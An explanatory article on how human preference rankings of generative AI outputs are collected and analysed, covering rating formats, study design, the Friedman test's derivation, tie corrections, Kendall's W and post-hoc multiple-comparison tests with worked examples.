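# Human preference rankings of generative AI outputs and the statistical tests used to analyse them

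## How people's rankings of AI outputs are collected

Human preference evaluation compares generative AI systems, which produce text, images, speech, music or computer code in response to a written instruction (a prompt). Researchers give several systems the same prompts, show people the results and ask which they prefer. A statistical test then helps to decide whether their preferences reflect a consistent difference between the systems or only chance variation from having a few people judge a few outputs. For three or more systems, researchers often use the Friedman test, which uses only the order in which each person ranked them.

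Raters are the people who judge the outputs. An item is one prompt and the systems' outputs for it, and $k$ is the number of systems.

Some AI tasks need no raters because anyone can check the answer. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, for example, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) had the language model GPT-4 count how often "mango" occurs in a list. A request for a short story or a logo has no single correct answer. A machine translation can at least be compared with a correct version written by a human translator, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that good stories are too diverse for that. Sometimes the standard of comparison has been lost. In *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction*, Sanchez, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested synthetic voices for people whose condition had already altered their speech, and they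 had no recordings of the speakers from before.

Software can check only some qualities of an AI output. In *PixelBench*, a set of pixel art test tasks by Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), software checks the canvas size and the number of colours, but clean silhouettes and a coherent palette need human judgement. Raters will disagree about such qualities, and the disagreement need not be error. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had professional designers judge AI-made adverts, web pages and videos for *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, and they treat part of the disagreement as a genuine difference in taste. A preference study therefore measures what a particular group of people likes, and another group may have different preferences.

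### Four ways to ask

In a full ranking, the rater puts all the outputs for an item in order. Hong and colleagues' raters dragged twelve artworks, shown as cards on a screen, into order from best to worst. In *GENFIG1*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had researchers rank six candidate versions of a paper's opening figure from 1 to 6, with ties allowed.

In a pairwise vote, a rater compares two outputs. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, gave raters two anonymous recordings and four options: A, B, both good, or both bad. With $k$ systems there are $k(k-1)/2$ possible pairs, so comparing every pair once takes six votes per item for four systems and 66 for twelve. Pairwise votes can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which cannot happen within a single full ranking. To turn many votes into a single ranking,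 researchers often fit a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each system and uses these strengths to calculate the chance that one system beats another.

In a best-worst choice, the rater sees a small set of outputs, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. Sanchez and colleagues had listeners do this with four voices per screen. These two choices are enough to order most of the pairs in the set. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives an example in which A is best and D is worst, so five of the six pairs have an order and only B against C is unknown. To turn the choices into scores, *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) takes the share of times raters chose an item as best and subtracts the share of times they chose it as worst, which gives a number between −1 and 1.

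On a rating scale, raters give each output its own score, often from 1 to 5 (a Likert scale). For *LLM Review* (2026), nine students scored science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 and were told that there were no right or wrong answers. Ratings suit long outputs. *POLARIS* (2026), which concerns long stories, had raters score one text at a time to avoid the much heavier mental load expected from comparing texts side by side.

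| Format | What the rater does with four outputs | Pairs that one answer puts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Orders all four | 6 of 6, fewer with ties |
| Pairwise vote | Picks one of two | 1 of 6 |
| Best-worst choice | Names the best and the worst | 5 of 6 |
| Rating scale | Scores each of the four | 6 of 6, less any equal scores |

The table gives pair counts but not reliability, which has to be measured in experiments such as the one in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017).

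Ratings can be converted to ranks by ordering each rater's scores. Suppose a rater gives systems A, B, C and D the scores 5, 3, 3 and 2. A gets rank 1 and D gets rank 4. B and C tie for second and third place, so each gets the mean rank, 2.5. Ranks don't record how far apart the scores were, so the scores 5, 2, 2 and 1 would produce the same ranks. But they make it possible to compare a rater who never goes below 4 with one who uses the whole scale. Ratings can also be converted to pairwise votes. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) counts the higher of two ratings as a win and equal ratings as a tie. Its ratings come from an AI judge, but the rule works the same way for people.

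### One study from prompts to table

Imagine a team that wants to compare four image generators, A to D, on 20 prompts with four raters.

Researchers fix the prompts before anyone sees an output. Otherwise, someone could unintentionally keep the prompts on which a favoured system does well. *RARE* (2026), a paper on models that write film and animation scripts, used 60 test prompts selected by a fixed computer rule that did not depend on any script's score. After the prompts are fixed, each system answers every prompt, and the researchers store the outputs so that all raters judge the same ones.

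The team then hides the names of the systems, a step known as blinding, because a rater who knows that a picture comes from a famous company may judge the company instead of the picture. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the participants put 62 questions to ten models, so all identifying labels were removed from the 620 answers before the rating began. Hopkins and colleagues gave their systems codenames. Even without the label, a rater who knows a system's usual style may recognise it.

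The position of outputs also needs to be controlled, because people may favour whatever comes first or is on the left. Hong and colleagues drew a new random order for every rater and every task. With few raters, chance alone can still put one system first too often, and a balanced Latin square prevents that. For four systems, the first rater sees A, B, D, C from left to right, the second B, C, A, D, the third C, D, B, A and the fourth D, A, C, B. Every system then appears in every position once and directly follows every other system once. A team can also check for position bias afterwards if some comparisons are repeated with the positions swapped, since a rater who picks the same position both times is choosing by position. *ScoreDial* (2026), an image generation study in which raters compared two rows of pictures, repeated eight of the 40 pairs with the rows swapped.

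Before collecting any answers, the team also has to decide whether raters can declare a tie. *ScoreDial* had no tie option in its comparison of rows. *RARE* allowed ties, but only when raters could not tell the overall quality of two scripts apart. A rater who has no preference but is forced to choose will pick almost at random, while a tired rater can use a tie option to avoid deciding. If ties are allowed, the team must also decide how to count them. *RARE* gives half a point for a tied pair of scripts.

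It is best to store the raw answers with one line per judgment: who judged, which prompt, which systems, in which positions, and the answer. Hopkins and colleagues' public files follow roughly this plan, with one file for votes (the two competitors and the winner) and another for ratings, and a shared prompt number links them. For a test on ranks, the team then folds these lines into a table with one column per system and one row per block. A block is the unit within which the systems compete with each other. Here it is the rater, so the 20 answers that a rater gave about each system have to shrink to one number. *SNR-Edit* (2026), which compares image-editing methods, does this by averaging each participant's ratings over 20 tasks. Ranking the averages within each row gives a table like this invented one:

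| Block | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 15 |

Every row adds up to 10, or $k(k+1)/2$ in general, whatever the rater's preferences. If the raters had no common preference, the column sums would all be near 10 too. Here they run from 5 to 15, and the Friedman test calculates how often chance alone would spread them that far. There are $n = 4$ blocks.

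### What the rows stand for

The way the table is built determines what a positive result means. The team could instead have used one row per prompt and averaged the four raters' answers in each cell, which would have made $n = 20$.

Suppose three raters compare systems A and B on 100 prompts, and two always prefer A while the third always prefers B. With prompts as blocks, A wins the majority on all 100 prompts, which is too consistent to put down to luck, so the majority of these raters would very probably favour A on further prompts of the same kind. With raters as blocks, A wins two out of three, which is no evidence of what a fourth person would prefer. Both calculations are valid, but the first generalises to new prompts and the second to new raters.

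In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three raters scored the emoji summaries that eight systems had written for 290 Bangla sentences, giving 6,960 ratings with none missing. The ratings can be grouped by sentence, which gives 290 rows and evidence about other sentences, or by rater, which gives three rows and evidence about other speakers of Bangla.

The underlying mistake is called the fixed-effect fallacy, which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. Ball and colleagues retell its classic illustration, in which one experimenter sets out to show that people handle nouns better than verbs, and another sets out to show the reverse, using a different list of words. People in fact handle both equally well, but each experimenter may still find a statistically significant difference, because a test that treats the words as fixed supports conclusions only about the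 words on the list. The same mistake can occur in a preference study when the test treats the prompts or the raters as fixed.

A related error is pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated judgments by the same person, or on the same item, as independent evidence. Hong and colleagues' ten raters each ranked 100 tasks, which makes 1,000 ranking lists, but an analysis with $n = 1{,}000$ would treat the lists as if they came from 1,000 different people. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a study of image safety, describes its 1,000 ratings as corresponding to 100 pairs of materials and five raters, "rather than 1,000 independent experimental units". Researchers who want to generalise to new raters and new items at once need a model with a separate term for each, such as the ordinal regression covered in later sections. Even then, the results apply only to people like the raters, and volunteers may differ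 from other people.

Most generators give a different output each time, even for the same prompt, which complicates comparisons between systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a system as a lottery over possible outputs. If a study generates one output per prompt and treats raters as the blocks, every row rests on the same outputs, so a lucky set of pictures looks the same as a better system. With prompts as blocks, each row has its own outputs, so this luck counts as part of the variation between rows. The direct remedy is to generate several outputs per prompt. Hopkins and colleagues list the lack of repeated sampling among their limitations. Hong and colleagues had three of their twelve systems repeat all 100 tasks twice more, but the repeats were scored by an AI judge, not the human raters.

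Claims about a whole class of systems, for example that people prefer the outputs of large models to those of small ones, need evidence from enough systems in each class. Each system is a column of the table, so adding rows does not increase the number of systems. A study with two large and two small models has only two examples of each, however many people vote.

### The statistical vocabulary

Ranks and ratings are ordinal data, which means they give an order but not the distances between positions. First place may be far ahead of second or barely ahead. Similarly, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a rater using a Likert scale may feel the step from 1 to 2 to be larger than the step from 2 to 3.

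Many common statistical tests assume a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve centred on the mean. About 95% of its values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation measures how far values typically are from the mean). Ratings from 1 to 5 can take only five values, with none below 1 or above 5, so they fit the curve roughly at best. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of sample sizes in language research, treats ratings as normal for convenience and calls this "an imperfect assumption".

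A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the systems do not differ. Suppose ten raters each choose between A and B, and nine choose A. Under the null hypothesis, each rater is equally likely to choose either system, so the chance of a split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, or about 0.02. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the systems are equally good, and a large p-value does not show that they are.

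A large p-value may only mean that the study was too small. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Suppose 70% of all potential raters prefer output A to output B. With ten raters, p falls below 0.05 only if at least nine agree (an eight-to-two split gives 0.11), so the power is about 15%. With 50 raters, it is about 78%. In a full study, power depends on the number of items as well as the number of raters.

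The coin-flip calculation is a sign test, which uses only the direction of each preference. It is non-parametric, meaning that it does not assume the data follow a particular distribution such as the normal. The Friedman test is also non-parametric. The paired t-test is parametric because it uses the average difference between two systems' ratings and assumes those differences are roughly normal. The sign test and the Friedman test still require independent blocks, so the figure of 0.02 would be meaningless if the ten votes above had come from two people voting five times each.

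## The mathematics of the Friedman test

The economist Milton Friedman published the test in 1937. To see how it works, suppose ten raters each put the outputs of three systems in order, with these invented results:

| Order, best to worst | Raters | Rank of A | Rank of B | Rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
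| Sum of ranks | 10 | 14 | 20 | 26 |

A system's rank is one more than the number of systems the rater placed above it, so its rank sum is the number of raters plus the number of comparisons it lost. Three of the ten raters placed B above A and one placed C above A, so A's rank sum is 10 + 4 = 14. If the raters had no common preference, all three sums would be near 20.

### Ranks under the null hypothesis

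The null hypothesis is that the systems are interchangeable for every rater, so all $k!$ possible orders are equally likely ($k!$ means $k \times (k-1) \times \dots \times 1$, which is 6 for three systems). The test also assumes that the blocks, here the raters, are independent of each other (Gaunt and Reinert, 2021, *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of Friedman's statistic by Stein's method*). Raters may differ in how generous they are, because ranking removes that difference. Under this hypothesis, the ranks have the same distribution whatever the distribution of the original ratings, so the test doesn't require the ratings to be normally distributed.

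A system's rank in one row is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to $k$, so its mean is $(k+1)/2$. The mean of the squared ranks is $(k+1)(2k+1)/6$. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance, $(k^2-1)/12$. For three systems, the mean is 2 and the variance is 2/3.

The ranks within a row depend on each other, because a rater who puts A first has only second and third place left for B and C. Every row has the same total, so the variance of the total is zero. That variance is the sum of the $k$ variances of the individual ranks and $k(k-1)$ covariances (a covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together). The covariances must therefore cancel the variances, which makes each covariance $-(k+1)/12$. Dividing by the variance of a single rank gives a correlation of $-1/(k-1)$ between any two ranks in a row, or $-1/2$ for three systems.

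### The statistic Q

Because the rows are independent, the means and variances of a system's ranks add across rows. Under the null hypothesis, the rank sum $R_j$ of system $j$ has mean $n(k+1)/2$ and variance $n(k^2-1)/12$. In the example, these are 20 and 6.67, and the standard deviation is 2.58. A's sum is 6 below the mean and C's is 6 above it, so each is 2.32 standard deviations away. B's sum equals the mean.

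Friedman's statistic, $Q$, squares these standardised distances, adds them up and multiplies the total by $(k-1)/k$. Without the last step, the average under the null hypothesis would be $k$. But only $k-1$ of the rank sums are free to vary, since the last one follows from the others, and the factor brings the average down to $k-1$. In the example, the squared distances are 5.4, 0 and 5.4, so $Q = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 10.8 = 7.2$. In general,

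$$Q = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}R_j^2 \;-\; 3n(k+1).$$

The second form is quicker by hand. For the ten raters it gives $\tfrac{12}{120}(196+400+676) - 120 = 127.2 - 120 = 7.2$ again.

### From Q to a p-value

A rank sum adds one independent rank from each rater, so with enough raters its distribution is close to normal. $Q$ then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $k-1$ squared independent standard normal values. For two degrees of freedom, the probability of a value of at least $x$ is $e^{-x/2}$, so the p-value in the example is $e^{-3.6} = 0.027$.

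The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation to the distribution of $Q$ when $n$ is small. Gaunt and Reinert calculate that the two have the same mean, but that the variance of $Q$ is $2(k-1)(1-1/n)$ instead of $2(k-1)$. For ten raters and three systems, that is 3.6 instead of 4. They also prove that, for averages of smooth functions of $Q$, the error shrinks in proportion to $k/n$ and no faster, so a study with more systems needs more raters for the same accuracy. The error in a p-value is harder to bound because $Q$ takes only discrete values. For three systems, their upper bound on this error falls below 1 only when there are more than a million raters, so it is uninformative for a real panel. Accurate p-values for small panels have to come from exact counting or simulation.

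Exact counting is possible because the null hypothesis makes every table of ranks equally likely. Ten raters with six possible orders each can produce $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 tables. In 1,833,948 of them $Q$ is 7.2 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.030. A computer can add one rater at a time and keep a tally of the possible rank sums, without listing all the tables. For larger studies, it can draw a large random sample of tables instead. The manual of SPSS Exact Tests, a statistics package, recommends exact methods when data are "small, sparse, heavily tied, or unbalanced".

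The exact p-value and its chi-squared approximation can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. *Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks* (Quade, 1979) gives an example with three treatments and seven blocks in which $Q$ is 6.0. The exact p-value is 0.051, while the chi-squared approximation gives 0.0498.

When two raters rank three systems, the Friedman test cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. The second rater has a one-in-six chance of matching the first by luck, so even full agreement gives an exact p-value of only 0.17. Full agreement among three raters gives 1/36, or 0.028, but the next most extreme result has a p-value of 0.19, according to the exact values in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures* (Jan and Shieh, 2025). If just one of the three raters swaps two neighbouring systems, the result is therefore no longer significant.

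### Ties

The formula for $Q$ assumes that every row contains the full set of ranks from 1 to $k$. As *Relating the Friedman test adjusted for ties, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel mean score test* explains, it needs an adjustment when raters declare ties and the tied systems share a mean rank. A row with ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4 is less spread out than one with 1, 2, 3 and 4. A group of $t$ tied systems lowers the sum of squared deviations in its row by $(t^3-t)/12$, so the uncorrected $Q$ is too small. The usual correction divides it by

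$$1-\frac{\sum(t^3-t)}{n(k^3-k)},$$

where the sum covers every tied group in the table.

The earlier table of four raters and four image generators has rank sums of 5, 8.5, 11.5 and 15 and a single tied pair, which gives an uncorrected $Q$ of 8.175. The pair contributes $2^3 - 2 = 6$, so the divisor is $1 - 6/240 = 0.975$ and the corrected $Q$ is 8.38. The chi-squared p-value falls from 0.043 to 0.039. A single tie changes the result little, but ratings on a five-point scale may produce ties in almost every row.

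A rater who ties all the systems has no effect on the corrected $Q$, because their ranks add the same amount to every rank sum and the correction cancels their contribution to $n$. In the corrected test, indifference therefore doesn't count as evidence that the systems are equally good. If eight of ten raters had no preference, the result would depend only on the other two, so a report should include the number of raters who tied all the systems.

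### Kendall's W and the F version

An analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the variation in a table into parts with different sources, and it can be applied to ranks. In the ten-rater example, the 30 ranks have a mean of 2, and their squared deviations from it add up to 20. None of this variation lies between raters, because every row has the same mean. The systems' mean ranks are 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, and the differences between them account for $10 \times (0.36 + 0 + 0.36) = 7.2$. The remaining 12.8 reflects disagreement among the raters. (The systems' part equals $Q$ here only because there are three systems. In general, it is $k(k+1)Q/12$.)

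Kendall's $W$, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1939, is the systems' share of the total:

$$W = \frac{Q}{n(k-1)} = \frac{7.2}{20} = 0.36.$$

Kendall's $W$ is 1 if all the raters give the same order and 0 if all the rank sums are equal. Quade's formulas relate it to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters, which is $(nW-1)/(n-1)$ for $n$ raters, or 0.29 in the example. This average is often easier to interpret because its expected value is zero when raters order systems at random, whereas the expected value of $W$ is $1/n$, which is 0.1 for ten raters but 0.33 for three. A $W$ of 0.36 from three raters would therefore be about what chance produces.

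The same split leads to the F version of the test, which Iman and Davenport studied in 1980. It divides each part of the variation by its degrees of freedom and takes the ratio, which is $(7.2/2)/(12.8/18) = 5.06$ in the example. It can also be calculated directly from $Q$:

$$F = \frac{(n-1)Q}{n(k-1)-Q}.$$

An F distribution with $k-1$ and $(n-1)(k-1)$ degrees of freedom, here 2 and 18, gives $p = 0.018$. $F$ rises whenever $Q$ does, so both versions order all possible tables the same way from least to most extreme and differ only in their p-values. When all raters agree, the denominator of $F$ is zero and $F$ is infinite, but the exact p-value can still be calculated as $(1/k!)^{n-1}$.

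Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, prefers the F version because the chi-squared version is too conservative, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than the nominal 5%. Jan and Shieh find that the F version often errs in the other direction. They propose a third version, which replaces the denominator's $n(k-1)$ with $n(k+1)-2$ and adjusts the degrees of freedom to match. To compare the versions, they simulated 100,000 sets of data without any real difference for each combination of $k$ and $n$. At the 5% level, the false-positive rates were:

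| Systems | Blocks | Chi-squared | Iman–Davenport F | Jan and Shieh's F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 5 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 10 | 4.5% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

With three systems and ten blocks, the versions reject equally often at the 5% level because $Q$ cannot fall between 5.6 and 6.2, and all their 5% thresholds lie in that gap. Their p-values still differ. The exact value for the ten raters, 0.030, is closer to the chi-squared value of 0.027 than to the F value of 0.018. With more systems, the chi-squared version does worse. For five systems and three blocks, a $Q$ of 8.27 has an exact p-value of 0.056, while the chi-squared version gives 0.082, the Iman–Davenport version 0.035 and Jan and Shieh's version 0.052. With few raters, it seems best to use the exact p-value whenever software can calculate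 it, and to choose the version before seeing the results.

### When the test fits

The Friedman test suits a study of three or more systems in which each block contains a ranking of all the systems, the blocks are independent, and the researchers trust only the order of the judgments.

With two systems, it reduces to the sign test. Suppose $a$ of $n$ raters prefer A. A's rank sum is then $a + 2(n-a) = 2n - a$, B's is $n + a$, and both have an expected value of $3n/2$. Putting these into the formula gives

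$$Q = \frac{(2a-n)^2}{n},$$

which is the square of the number of standard deviations between $a$ and the $n/2$ expected from coin flips. If nine of ten raters choose A, $Q$ is 6.4 and the chi-squared p-value is 0.011, about half the exact sign test value of 0.02. With two systems and few raters, there is no reason to use the approximation, since the exact calculation takes one line.

How to treat ties is a matter of judgment in the sign test too. Demšar argues that they support the null hypothesis and should be split evenly between the two sides, whereas the tie-corrected Friedman statistic leaves them out. If eight raters prefer A, none prefers B and two have no preference, leaving out the ties gives eight to zero and $p = 0.008$, while splitting them gives nine to one and $p = 0.02$.

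The Friedman test needs complete blocks. The `friedman.test` function in the statistics language R requires exactly one value for each combination of block and system, and it removes any block with a missing value. If a rater skips one of twelve outputs, the function also discards the other eleven judgments. If outputs are missing by accident, researchers can use the Skillings–Mack test, a version of the Friedman test that allows missing values.

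Sometimes the gaps are deliberate, because nobody wants to rank twelve long stories. James Durbin published a test for this situation in 1951. It needs a balanced design, in which each rater ranks $s$ of the $k$ systems, each system appears in $r$ rows, and every pair of systems appears together in $\lambda$ rows. Seven systems, for example, can be divided into seven sets of three so that each system appears three times and each pair meets exactly once. As van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, write it (with different letters), Durbin's statistic is

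$$\frac{12}{k\lambda(s+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{r(s+1)}{2}\right)^2,$$

and it has approximately the same chi-squared distribution as $Q$, with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. If every rater ranks every system, then $s = k$ and $\lambda = r = n$, and the formula becomes Friedman's. If each rater sees only two systems, the data are pairwise votes. Van Elteren and Noether note that the test then equals the large-sample form of a test from the Bradley–Terry model.

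Each appearance of a system gives less information in a smaller set. Under van Elteren and Noether's formula, an appearance in a set of three gives two thirds as much information as one in a full ranking of seven. This comparison assumes that raters judge seven outputs as carefully as three. If they get tired or lose track when ranking seven, smaller sets may be better.

Quade lists only one assumption for tests on within-block ranks, that the blocks are independent, and calculating $Q$ does not show whether it holds. Entering each of the ten rankings twice, the simplest form of pseudo-replication, would double $Q$ to 14.4 and lower the p-value from 0.027 to 0.0007 without adding any raters. Raters who discuss the outputs before they answer also violate the assumption.

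The Friedman test also handles only one factor. Suppose a team runs four image generators with short and long prompts and ranks all eight combinations. The test can show that the combinations differ, but it can't separate the effect of the generator from the effect of prompt length, or show whether one generator benefits more from long prompts. Answering those questions requires a model with a term for each factor, such as ordinal regression.

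### What ranking costs

If the ratings measure distances, ranking them discards that information. In Quade's example, the exact Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.051, ordinary ANOVA on the original numbers gave 0.010, and Quade's own method, which gives more weight to blocks with widely separated values, gave 0.005. But Quade's method compares spreads between blocks, and with human ratings a wide spread may mean only that the rater tends to use the whole scale.

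Statisticians measure the cost as relative efficiency, which compares the numbers of blocks that two tests need to reach the same power. Van Elteren and Noether derived the large-sample efficiency of the Friedman test relative to ANOVA:

$$E = \frac{12k}{k+1}\left(\sigma\int f^2(x)\,dx\right)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the density curve of the random variation in the ratings and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the expression in brackets is $1/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, so the efficiency is $\frac{3}{\pi}\cdot\frac{k}{k+1}$, or about $0.955\,k/(k+1)$. With three systems the efficiency is 0.72, so ANOVA with 72 raters has about the same power as the Friedman test with 100. The loss is greatest with few systems because a short ranking contains little information.

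Jan and Shieh list the value of the integral for three other distributions, from which the formula gives these efficiencies:

| Distribution of the variation | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Uniform (flat, with sharp limits) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| Exponential (strongly skewed) | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.73 |

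Values above 1 mean that the Friedman test needs fewer raters than ANOVA. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than a normal one does. A single extreme rating can greatly increase ANOVA's estimate of random variation and hide a real difference, but its rank is always between 1 and $k$.

These figures apply when there are many blocks and the differences between systems are small. Van Elteren and Noether knew of small-sample results only for two systems. In that case, with normal data, the sign test does much better than its large-sample figure, so they suggest treating the large-sample values as minimums. Using a large-sample formula to plan a small study is riskier, because the formula can overstate power. In one of Jan and Shieh's cases, with three systems one standard deviation apart and exponential variation, an older large-sample formula predicts 92% power from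 three blocks, but the power in simulation was 27%. The formula doesn't account for the fact that three blocks can produce a significant result only if they all rank the systems identically. The efficiency formula also assumes a continuous scale, so it doesn't directly apply to ratings from 1 to 5.

Friedman's test and ANOVA often agree in practice. Demšar reproduces a comparison that Friedman published in 1940, covering 56 independent problems. At the 5% level, the two tests gave the same result on 50 of them. Friedman's test alone was significant in four cases and ANOVA alone in two. The comparison doesn't show which test was right in those six cases, because nobody knew the true differences.

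### What a significant result leaves open

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the rank sums differ by more than chance would explain, but it doesn't identify which systems differ. In the ten-rater example, nine raters preferred A to C, but only seven preferred A to B. If A and B were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The overall p-value of 0.027 therefore doesn't establish that A is better than B. In an example from Demšar, four algorithms tested on 14 data sets had mean ranks of 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14. The F version of the Friedman test rejected the null hypothesis at the 5% level, but a follow-up test at the same level found no significant difference even between the best and worst algorithms.

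The p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. Since $Q = n(k-1)W$, the same level of agreement gives a smaller p-value as raters are added. With three systems and a $W$ of 0.36, five raters give a chi-squared p-value of 0.17 and 20 raters give 0.0007. With 200 raters, even a $W$ of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.00005, although the raters hardly agree. A report of the test should therefore include $W$ and the mean ranks. The mean ranks do not measure quality either, because they depend on which other systems took part. If a new system is ranked between A and B by every rater who prefers A to B, but by none who prefer B to A, A's mean rank improves relative to B's even though every rater still puts A and B in the same order.

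Ranks also don't measure whether the top-ranked output is good enough to use. If all ten raters rank three unusable translations in the same order, $W$ is 1 and the p-value is tiny. Researchers who need to know whether people would accept the best output have to ask them directly, for example with a rating scale or a "both bad" option.

A non-significant result can also hide strong preferences. Suppose five raters order the systems A, B, C and the other five order them C, B, A. All three rank sums are 20, so $Q$ is 0 and the p-value is 1. Yet all ten raters put B second, which would have a probability of 1 in 59,049 if they ranked at random. The raters clearly have preferences, but the two groups' preferences are opposite, and the Friedman test detects only a shared order. When people's tastes differ, the individual rankings are worth examining as well as the sums.

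## Testing which systems differ

For the ten raters, the exact Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.030, but it doesn't show which of the systems A, B and C differ. To find out, researchers compare the systems in pairs with follow-up tests, also known as post-hoc tests. The sign test gives these results:

| Pair | Raters for the first and second system | Difference in mean rank | Sign test p-value |
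|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 9 and 1 | 1.2 | 0.021 |
| A and B | 7 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.34 |
| B and C | 7 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.34 |

The result for A and C is significant at the 0.05 level when taken alone. But it is the smallest of three p-values, and running several tests makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be small by chance.

### Correcting for several tests

If all the systems are equally good, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Three independent tests would have a 14% chance of at least one ($1 - 0.95^3$). Tests within one study can share a system, as A–B and A–C do, which lowers the chance to about 12% for three systems in a large study. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, which would give 3.3 false positives on average. Demšar reviewed papers from 1999 to 2003 at a leading machine learning conference and found only a few each year that corrected for multiple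 tests.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, $m$. This works even when the tests overlap, because the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For three pairs, the threshold is 0.05/3, or 0.0167, so the difference between A and C is no longer significant. Equivalently, one can multiply the p-value by three and compare the result, 0.064, with 0.05.

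Sture Holm published a less strict correction in 1979, and *MARS* (2026), a paper on comparing classifiers by rank, sets out its steps. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the researcher stops and treats that difference and all the remaining ones as non-significant. To see why this still limits false positives, suppose that three of ten null hypotheses are true. All three are still in the list when the first false positive occurs, so the threshold is then at most $0.05/3$, the Bonferroni threshold for three tests.

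One of Demšar's examples compares an untuned algorithm with three tuned versions of it, giving p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. Only the first difference is significant under the Bonferroni correction. The second is also significant under Holm's correction, because its p-value only has to be below 0.025. Holm's correction doesn't help for the ten raters, because the threshold for the smallest p-value is the same under both methods.

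Demšar's example also shows the benefit of choosing comparisons in advance. Comparing all four algorithms with each other takes six tests, and he found no significant differences that way. Comparing only the untuned version with the others takes three tests, and he found two significant differences after Holm's correction. A team that only wants to know whether its new system beats the existing ones can likewise compare just that system with each of the others, provided it decides to do so before seeing the results.

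With exactly three systems, an initial Friedman test can replace the correction. If all three are equal, the Friedman test is significant, and the analysis continues, only 5% of the time. If they are not all equal, at most one pair can be equal, so only one follow-up test could give a false positive. By this reasoning, the difference between A and C is significant after all, with its uncorrected p-value of 0.021. This doesn't work for four or more systems, because several pairs can be equal while others differ.

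### The Nemenyi test

The Nemenyi test, from 1963, compares mean ranks instead of counting votes. Two systems differ significantly if their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two mean ranks when all the systems are interchangeable. From the variances and covariances of ranks, the difference between two ranks in one row has variance $2(k^2-1)/12 + 2(k+1)/12$, which simplifies to $k(k+1)/6$. The multiplier $q$ is chosen so that, among $k$ equally good systems, the highest and lowest mean ranks are at least $q$ of these standard deviations apart only 5% of the time, so the test needs no further correction for multiple comparisons. Demšar lists $q$ as 1.960 for two systems, 2.343 for three, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten.

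For the ten raters, the critical difference is $2.343 \times \sqrt{12/60} = 1.05$. The mean ranks of A and C are 1.2 apart, so A and C differ significantly under the Nemenyi test, but not under the sign test with Holm's correction.

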